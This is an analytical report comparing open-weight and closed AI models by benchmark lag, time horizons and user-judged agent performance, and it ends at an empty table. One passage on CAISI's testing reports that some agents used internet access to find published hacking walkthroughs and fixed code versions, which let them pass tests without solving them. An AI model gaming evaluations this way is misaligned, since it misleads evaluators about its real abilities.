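Raschka used it in December 2026 to measure how far behind open-weight models had been since May 2024. He took the day on which a model's weights became public and looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score. He gives these figures for the main releases:

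| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

The lags follow no clear trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest, but Llama's, more than two years earlier, was only a week longer. Ergo's lag is long because it was only the best American open-weight model, and K3.1 Pro was already ahead of it.

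On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American one, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. By this measure, K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Ergo. But the order of the two is not certain, because Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beat K3.1 Pro on tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, though both were far behind Opus 5.5.

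K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by one day each day until someone publishes better weights, and then it drops. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out, the best models with downloadable weights scored 32. A week later, the weights of K3.1 Pro, which had scored 46, were published.

The measured lag depends on the day of measurement. Suppose a new leading open-weight model comes out every T days and matches the closed frontier of L days earlier. The lag is L on release day and grows to almost L + T just before the next release, with an average of L + T/2. If L is 64 days and T is 100 days, roughly the time between the release of Kimi K3's weights and those of K3.1 Pro, the lag grows from 64 days to almost 164 and averages 114. Release-day figures like those in the table therefore show the lag at its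 lowest, while Epoch's daily average also includes the days between releases.

The lag varied much more in an earlier series. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index to compare 324 open-weight models, 23 of which had beaten every earlier open-weight model. These 23 models' lag behind the frontier peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time of the comparison, was 3.4 months behind.

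The peak of almost ten months is doubtful. In version 4.1, DeepSeek V3 only matches Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. In Epoch's October 2025 data, it scores above the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the earliest closed models ahead of it are OpenAI's o1 models from September 2024. That would make the lag about three and a half months. The likely reason for the difference is that version 4.1 consists of tests hard enough for 2026 models. Older models score close to the bottom on them, and yaroslavvb warns that their ranking there is noisy. Without that one data point, the evidence for a large gap that has since closed is much weaker.

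### Looking back and looking forward

Raschka's measure is a backward-looking lag, meaning how long ago a closed model first became as good as a given open-weight model. A forward-looking lag is the time from a given closed model's release until an open-weight model matches it. A developer about to impose a restraint needs the forward-looking figure, because it wants to know how long today's model will stay unmatched.

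The two can differ a lot for the same release. On yaroslavvb's figures, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which put it 3.4 months behind when it came out. Cloutier and colleagues, using a different set of tests, started from the older GPT-5.2 and found that no open-weight model passed it until GLM-5.2, six months later. A good open-weight release can pass several closed models at once, and the lag is longest for the oldest of them.

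In the saw-tooth example, the newest closed model that an open release matches is 64 days old at that point. A closed model released a day later goes unmatched until the next open release, when it is almost 164 days old. The forward-looking lag averages 114 days, the same as the backward-looking lag averaged over all days. A developer that reads of a 64-day lag in the news and expects its restraint to bind for two months would therefore usually underestimate how long it binds.

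Forward-looking figures have their own bias because they exist only for closed models that an open-weight model has already matched. On 3 December 2026, no open-weight model had matched Fable 5.2's score of 368, so its lag was still unknown. Leaving out such cases makes the average lag too short if the newest models turn out to be harder to match.

Cloutier and colleagues also object to measuring the whole period on one scale. They argue that every benchmark belongs to an era, because its makers design it to separate the models of the day, and new benchmarks replace it once developers have improved their scores so much that it no longer does. They divide the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, and test each era's models on benchmarks from that era. The early scaling benchmarks included school mathematics problems and short programming exercises, while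 the agentic ones are long tasks in software engineering, research and office work.

Seen this way, the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done and catch up. In the first era, no open-weight model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, until Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024. In the second, OpenAI's o1-preview stayed ahead for 8.5 months, until a new version of DeepSeek-R1 passed it in May 2025. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with each era.

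That conclusion rests on three cases, and the third depends on where the era starts. SemiAnalysis starts it with Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable as an agent, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's tests. Counting from GPT-5.2 gives six months, which is shorter than 8.5 months but more than half of it. SemiAnalysis also admits that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on its tests, though its staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

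The idea of cycles is more convincing than the halving. It explains why an average lag can mislead a developer whose restricted model does something new. The model's lead may barely show up in an index full of older tests, and followers have to discover the method before they can copy it. They can catch up sooner with a model that is only somewhat better at a familiar kind of task.

### The unreleased frontier

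The closed models in all these comparisons are publicly available or at least have published test results. Epoch notes that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or business reasons, and its index includes only models with enough public results. Its May 2026 data list Google DeepMind's mathematics system, AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and give it no score. Raschka likewise cautions that laboratories may have reached the scores in his series earlier with private models.

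The delay between training and release can be longer than the public lag. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Ergo matched Fable 5's ability 175 days after that release. If Anthropic already had a model that capable in February, Ergo reached that level about nine and a half months after Anthropic did.

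Every public lag is therefore a lower bound on how far downloadable models trail the best models that laboratories hold. The gap between the laboratories themselves could be smaller than the public lag, because open-weight developers also hold unreleased models. Moonshot, for example, sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, and must have had the model for some time before that.

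The public lag is still the right figure for a restraint on a model that is already on sale, because customers lose only what they could otherwise have bought. If a developer instead keeps a new ability private for four months and then sells it with a limit, the public goes without unrestricted access for those four months as well as for the later period when the limit binds. The extra months lengthen what Toner calls the adaptation buffer only if the developer publishes its test results when those months begin.

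## The lag measured by held-out tests

Most of the benchmarks behind the broad indices are public, so a developer can train a model on the questions or on close imitations of them. The score then overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar tasks, and an open-weight model can appear to catch up sooner than it does. Held-out benchmarks are meant to prevent this by keeping their tasks private. Evaluators who used them in 2026 put the best open-weight models roughly six to ten months behind closed ones, compared with two to six months on the broad indices. Some of that difference has causes other than the tasks being private.

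### How a public test can mislead

Training data includes much of the public internet, where benchmark questions appear with their answers in papers, code and forum posts. Developers can filter them out but may miss some. They can also tune a model to a benchmark without using its questions, by writing thousands of practice tasks in the same format or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best. The model gets better at that kind of task but may not improve at others.

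Agents can also look up answers during a test, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its own testing. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, some agents found published walkthroughs. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in public software. CAISI had given the agents internet access so that they could install software, and some used it to look up newer versions of the code, in which the maintainers had long since fixed the bugs.

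Even without a leak, a developer can choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work and none covered long documents, cybersecurity or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps private, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

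Closed developers can do all of this too. Contamination shortens the measured lag only if open-weight developers do more of it, or gain more from it. They might, because the big closed developers have more business customers and more varied data, and so depend less on benchmark scores. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it directly.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran different tests and found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains and committed to its overall set in advance, so it could not pick tests by their results.

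Two of the nine tests were wholly or mostly private. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and CAISI runs hidden checks on the result. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples. CAISI used the "semi-private" set of these puzzles, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen. The table gives the percentage scores.

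| Test | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (hard science problems) | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
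| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (the same) | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (the same) | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

CAISI combined the scores with a simple form of item response theory, weighting the five domains equally, and expressed each model's ability as an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have. GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260, Opus 4.6 at 999, V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, at 749. The margins of error were between 27 and 46 points. On this scale, a difference between two models translates into a ratio between their odds of solving the same task:

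ratio of odds = 10^(difference / 400)

The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro corresponds to an odds ratio of about 14. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

CAISI's eight-month gap is between American and Chinese models. It approximates the gap between closed and open-weight models because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. The two gaps aren't identical, though, since some Chinese models are closed.

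V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench but by no more than 3 on any of the mathematics tests. This difference does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public tests. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, has almost the same profile. It scored within four points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight tests for which CAISI reports both, including a good result at fixing bugs and a poor one on PortBench. OpenAI may have trained towards public tests as well, but a simpler explanation is that the mathematics tests, on which every model scores at least 90%, have become too easy to show much of a gap. The widest gap in the table, 39 points, is on hacking puzzles that are public but hard.

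The eight-month figure depends on a few tests. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute the size of the Elo gap to V4 Pro's low scores on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles. Those three carry half the weight of the nine tests V4 Pro took, because two of them are the only test in their domain. CAISI also ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking set and estimated the full score, so a better measurement could raise or lower the estimated lag. Brand and Lambert also note that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard. That matters less, because the closed models lost points too. GPT-5.5 has about 85% on the leaderboard and 79% in CAISI's table. Some dependence on the hardest tests is unavoidable when every model gets nearly full marks on the others.

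Brand and Lambert's complaint about the scaffold is harder to settle. CAISI gave every model the same basic agent loop and a fixed allowance of tokens, while developers train their models to work in fuller scaffolds such as Claude Code or OpenCode. Brand and Lambert think this makes benchmark results understate what models can do. They mention Bun, a JavaScript tool whose port from Zig to Rust involved a million lines of changes.

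Better scaffolds would raise both sides' scores, but it isn't clear which side would gain more. In a later evaluation, CAISI found that an open-weight model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt its developer recommended, so an unfamiliar set-up can lower such a model's score. But in Anthropic's game experiment, the notes file helped the stronger model more. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to closed ones in real use than Lambert does.

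### Can anyone check CAISI?

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American industry. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's tasks include assessing "adversary" AI, and President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models.

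Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, describes that evaluation as industrial policy and complains of "secret benchmarks" whose results nobody can reproduce. Hartford makes open models and so has a stake in the argument too, but the complaint is fair, because outsiders can't check results from a secret test. In May 2026 CAISI said it planned to publish a fuller description of PortBench, which would help outsiders judge whether the tasks are sensible but would not let them confirm the scores.

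Any bias at CAISI would probably make the lag look too long. Still, anyone can repeat its public tests, and it publishes results that are unfavorable to American models. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, and it was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on most of the tests where CAISI compared costs. If a reader trusts none of the private results, only the public hacking puzzles still show a wide gap.

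### Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model that Moonshot released in November 2025, helps to separate the effect of keeping tests secret from the effect of the kind of task. CAISI judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model then available. All eight capability tests were public. Kimi scored 93% on one set of competition mathematics, slightly above GPT-5. It solved 40% of the challenges on Cybench, against 74% for GPT-5. It scored 56% at fixing bugs, against 67% for Claude Opus 4, which had been released more than five months before Kimi.

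So Kimi's lag was longer in agent work than in mathematics, even when none of the tests was secret. CAISI had found a similar pattern in September, when DeepSeek's models trailed by the most in software engineering and cybersecurity. The results on agent work are the ones that matter for limits on agents.

Seven months later the overall lag looked shorter. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 was less than three weeks old when GLM-5.2 came out.

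The fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six is weak evidence that open-weight models were catching up, because CAISI had changed its tests. It left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro did worst, so PortBench was the only private capability test left. Open-weight models made no measurable progress on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro 44%, with margins of error of around five points, while Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 78%. GLM-5.2 was also well below the 60% scored by Opus 4.6, a model from February. On that test alone, the lag was more than four months, but CAISI's figures do not show how much more.

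GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on two of the three mathematics tests and matched it on graduate-level science, so anyone who compared only those scores would have concluded that there was no lag.

CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards around them switched off, and one of them, Mythos Preview, was never on general sale. CAISI's scores therefore compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could buy. This is the useful comparison for a developer that is holding back an ability, because it wants to know when open-weight models will have the same ability.

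Newer models have since overtaken GLM-5.2. NIST reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3 and placed it significantly below the newest closed models on preliminary cyber tests. On general capability, scaling01 calculated a provisional score for K3 on Epoch's index and put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The same calculation on Artificial Analysis' index gave only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

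### Counting months between thresholds

CAISI fits one ability score to each model. A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, uses the benchmark scores directly. It divides each benchmark into thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses each threshold to when an open-weight model first does.

OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, came out on 12 September 2024 and crossed several benchmark thresholds. DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of them on 20 January 2025. Each threshold that both crossed counts as a 4.3-month gap, dated to R1's release. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers count only one. They also exclude a threshold if an untested model would probably have crossed it first and changed the gap.

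The roughly 110 remaining crossings imply that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since on both kinds of test. No benchmark is in both groups, so each trend is a partial check on the other.

The 8 to 10 months are not directly comparable with Raschka's release-day lags of two or three months, because the threshold method gives longer lags whenever an open release passes several thresholds at once. Suppose closed models first pass 40% in January, 45% in March and 50% in May, and an open-weight model released in July scores 52%. The open model passes those thresholds six, four and two months after the closed models did, for an average lag of four months. Raschka would compare it only with the latest closed model it had matched and report two months. On ARC-AGI-2,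 Kimi K2.5 passed one threshold about ten months after a closed model first did, although the model itself was less than ten months behind.

This doesn't explain why private benchmarks show a longer lag than public ones, since the method is the same for both. Contamination might, but the two groups also test different things. The private group includes research mathematics, abstract puzzles and METR's long software tasks, while the public group includes older exams such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All three benchmarks that the study classes as reasoning tests are private. As with CAISI's results, the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of difficulty. Developers also reported many of the public scores themselves, including about 70% of those on GSM8K, an early set of school mathematics problems. They tend to report results from favourable settings,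 which could make the measured public lag too short.

Some of the study's weaknesses make the private lag look longer than it is, including the way people run open-weight models. The owner of a private benchmark doesn't want to send the questions to a Chinese developer's API, so the owner often pays another company to host the model and delete the data afterwards. Bugs or careless settings at these hosts can cause a small, hard-to-notice drop in the model's scores. Closed models don't have this problem because their developers run them properly.

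CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, running them on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' scores. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, but this appears to be the version Z.ai serves to its users. CAISI still found lags of eight and six months, so bad hosting can't be the main cause of the gap.

Chance also tends to make the measured lag too long, because benchmark owners usually test more closed models than open-weight ones. Suppose a model's true level on a test is 48% and chance typically moves its score by two points. It then has about a 16% probability of reaching the 50% threshold in a single run. If testers try five closed models of that level and one open-weight model, the probability that at least one closed model crosses early is 58%, by the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse. The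 lag is then counted from too early a date. A method that fits all the scores together, as CAISI's and Epoch's do, depends less on a single lucky result.

Tests kept private from everyone else may still be exposed to some closed developers. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, and ARC-AGI's organisers can test closed models only by sending their semi-private puzzles through the companies' APIs. If this exposure raised the closed models' scores, they crossed thresholds earlier than their abilities warranted. That would lengthen the measured lag, while contamination of public tests by open-weight developers shortens it.

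The study's least secure finding is that the gap has grown since R1. Yaroslavvb's series, based on Artificial Analysis' index, shows the gap shrinking, although its peak just before R1 is doubtful. The threshold data also lacked important results, including an official ARC-AGI-2 score for V4 Pro. A score near the 46% that CAISI measured would have closed several gaps at once, some of about five months and others of eight or nine. This might have shortened the private lag and flattened the recent trend.

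### How much of the gap is left

Most of these corrections shorten the lag on private tests, though nobody has measured their combined effect. But CAISI and the threshold study both found a longer lag than the broad indices did, and their faults are mostly different. The study has no government sponsor with an interest in the answer, and CAISI ran the open models itself. For open-weight models released in spring and early summer 2026, a lag of six to eight months on difficult and unfamiliar tasks seems a reasonable estimate. Ten months is harder to defend, because the threshold method counts old gaps and closed models' scores that were high by chance.

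The true gap may be wider. Private benchmarks still consist of neat tasks with answers a computer can check, and developers train on many tasks of that kind. Ordinary work is messier, and companies with many business customers see more of it. Scaling01 adds that benchmark scores ignore how many tokens a model needs, and believes Kimi K3 uses them less efficiently than American models. CAISI's fixed token allowance partly accounts for this, but most comparisons do not.

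Some forecasts about open-weight models may also have been too pessimistic, though. In July 2026, scaling01 projected from trend lines that Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch. Scaling01 rated Fable 5 as almost equal to Mythos Preview, and by early November Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. The forecast used Epoch's index, so this doesn't refute it, but it suggests that Chinese models caught up sooner than the trend implied.

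K3.1 Pro fell much further behind Opus 5.5 once Artificial Analysis switched to the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which also shows why a developer should be careful with good news of that kind. The old questions may have been contaminated, or the new ones may be harder. Which explanation is right matters more for judging a developer's honesty than for estimating how long a restraint binds. Either way, a customer who needs an agent to rewrite an unfamiliar program gets little from an open-weight model that has matched the frontier only on familiar tests, so the restraint still binds.

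## Tests of open models as agents on long tasks

On long agent tasks graded by software, open-weight models trail closed ones by three to six months in most results, about the same as their general lag. The gap looks wider when real users judge the work.

There is reason to expect open models to lag more as agents than on question-and-answer tests, because an agent has to get through many steps that depend on each other. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it finishes the task 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 36% of the time. A difference that hardly shows on a question-and-answer test can therefore matter a lot on a long task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly observes that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge that single steps need.

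### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit, built the best-known measure of sustained agent work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it would complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they could and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent on every task six times and fits a curve to the results:

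P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

P is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which P is 50%. The constant k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve like the one in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of 92 minutes and a k of about 0.9. On this curve it would complete 80% of 20-minute tasks and 22% of six-hour ones.

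The horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so two hours of their work is closer to what a new hire would do in that time than to what someone who knows the project would do.

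METR can only measure a model's time horizon if it has enough tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January, only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. In May it added the result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, and that a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The frontier horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring for measurements of the lag, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, the open and closed horizons shift together and the number of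 months between them stays the same.

### Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek

Meta's Llama models led the open-weight field before people made much use of open models as agents. Cloutier and colleagues put Llama 2 at 39.9 on their index of early tests, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but those tests involved no agent work. Llama 4 Maverick, which followed DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, disappointed. METR's log of updates through May 2026 includes no Llama model, so the family has no time horizon. According to Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), by February 2026 every open-weight model that people were comparing with the frontier came from China.

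METR measured six Qwen and DeepSeek models in June 2025, running each one eight times on 131 tasks. The lags below come from its estimates and release dates. As in Raschka's method, each lag is the time from the release of the first closed model with at least the same horizon to the release of the open model.

| Open-weight model | Released | Horizon | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
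| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 min | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 min | GPT-4, March 2023 | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 min | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version), October 2024 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version), October 2024 | 5 months |
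| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 min | o1, December 2024 | 6 months |

METR concluded that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 had about the same autonomous abilities as the frontier models of late 2024. That is a lag of roughly six months, compared with the average lag of 3.5 months that Epoch found for general capability since 2023.

The individual lags are much less precise than they look. DeepSeek-V3's estimated horizon was about 15 seconds longer than that of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. If it had been 15 seconds shorter, its lag would have been six months instead of three and a half. The 95% interval for R1-0528 runs from 13 to 64 minutes, which includes the estimates for every leading closed model from June 2024 to February 2025. METR had also spent only about one working day per model trying to get the best performance, less than it had spent on some earlier models,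 and thought the models might do much better with a different scaffold.

R1-0528 fell further behind when the required success rate was higher. Its 50% horizon was a third as long as o3's, but the length of task it could complete 80% of the time was less than a fifth as long, at under 4 minutes against o3's 20. On tasks that o3 would complete 80% of the time, R1-0528 would succeed 57% of the time, according to METR's curves. Measured at 80% success, its lag would be eight and a half months. However, the same calculation shortens V3-0324's lag from five months to under four, so METR's data don't establish that open models generally lag more in reliability.

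METR has measured few open-weight models since. Its log lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking on 19 November 2025, then only closed models up to May 2026. That brings the total to eight open-weight models, counting each version separately, and none of them is a GLM. METR says it has limited capacity and prioritises tests relevant to the risks of autonomy. Open models also take extra work because METR has to find a suitable host for them. When it changed its task set in January, it left out some older models because they had been far from the frontier.

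### From months to task length

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in task length. Suppose the closed frontier's horizon doubles every D months, and open-weight models reach each level L months after closed ones. During those L months the closed horizon doubles L/D times, so at any moment the closed horizon is longer than the open one by

ratio = 2^(L / D)

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the horizons of closed models double every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 0.8 doubling times, which makes closed models' horizons 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long, the ratio Mozilla reports. Mozilla put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so the corresponding open-weight horizon would be about seven hours. The lag is close to Epoch's estimate of four months for general capability, which suggests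 that open-weight models trail about as far on long software tasks as they do overall.

Mozilla's figures aren't quite consistent, though. It gives open-weight models a doubling time of only 3.9 months. If their time horizon really doubles faster than that of closed models, the lag can't stay at 4.4 months. Open models would gain about 0.075 doublings a month on closed ones and close the gap of 0.8 doublings in 11 months.

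That forecast is not very reliable. So few open models were measured that the trend depends heavily on which ones METR chose. The change from Qwen2.5 to DeepSeek-R1 also cut the lag from 18 months to three within half a year. A catch-up of that size can happen only once, but fitting a line through it gives a permanently faster rate. The jump may also have been easier than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nearly all the horizons in the table fall between 2 and 30 minutes.

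A 50% horizon also doesn't support the sharp eight-hour limit that Mozilla draws for open-weight models. An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and it still completes some tasks several times longer.

The closed frontier has since moved well past 12 hours. METR published an update on 20 November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The frontier's horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The same lag in months now means a larger difference in task length:

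| Lag | Ratio if the frontier doubles every 5.5 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3.6 months | Open horizon when the closed one is 40 hours (3.6-month doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.8 | 22 hours |
| 4.4 months | 1.7 | 2.3 | 17 hours |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 3.2 | 13 hours |
| 8 months | 2.7 | 4.7 | 9 hours |

If a developer withheld week-long autonomous work and the lag were six months, its customers could still give a downloaded model a 13-hour job with a 50% chance of success. The last column is an extrapolation, since it applies the general lag to tasks for which METR's log lists no open-weight model. Horizons this long are also the least certain. The full title of METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal notes that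 the models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement.

### Kimi and GLM

Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by about five and six months on four agent benchmarks, on which the models averaged 56.3 in April 2026 and 72.4 in June. SemiAnalysis thinks open models have also improved in practical use. It says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic's agents a commercial success.

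Kimi K3 did very well on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office tasks in which an agent works through thousands of input files to produce documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that open models lag longer on agent tasks than on other tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model an Elo rating of 1543, second only to Claude Fable 5 with 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 1501. At those ratings, Fable 5 would win a head-to-head comparison with K3 about 54% of the time. Kimi K2.6 had scored only 816. Fable 5 was less than two months old when K3's weights came out. K3 met 51% of the graders' specific requirements, against 56% for Fable 5, and its weakest area was presentation.

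Open-weight models made no measurable progress on PortBench in the spring but a great deal on AA-Briefcase between April and July. Both tests are private and involve agents, so secrecy and long tasks alone don't explain the longer lags on private tests.

According to Mozilla, whose figures come mostly from developers' own tests, K3 scored 88.3% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, the public command-line benchmark, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 88.8%. Franzen reported that K3 scored only 13% on version 4.0. In October, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reported 65.7% on version 4.0 for K3's successor, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists the same score for Astra and a slightly lower one for Opus 5.5, so Moonshot doesn't seem to have understated its rivals' scores.

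An increase from 13% to about 66% in three months is remarkable, particularly as K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training. Moonshot credits much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. But on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, the same training raised the score only from 56% to 61%. One explanation is that more training fixed a specific weakness in K3, such as trouble handling the strict resource limits in version 4.0. Another is that Moonshot trained on close imitations of the benchmark's tasks.

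Moonshot also describes a project in which K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking and improved its controller across 167 assignments. The simulated person went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds. This shows that an open-weight model can sustain a long technical project, but Moonshot chose the example, so it isn't evidence of how often such projects fail.

### What users report

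Agent Arena ranks agents by how real people's sessions go. Arena, the company behind it, lets people use agents for their own work and assigns a model to each session at random, so a model can't score well by attracting easy tasks. Arena then compares the models on five signals:

- whether users mark a task as a success
- whether they praise the agent more than they complain
- whether the agent carries out corrections
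- how quickly it recovers from a failed command
- whether it tries to use tools that don't exist

It averages the signals into a "net improvement", meaning how much better or worse sessions go with that model than with a typical one in the pool.

When its weights came out in early November, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall. 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the result, says that Arena based the ranking on more than 17,500 sessions. The report gives scores for K3.1 Pro and K3:

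| Signal | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
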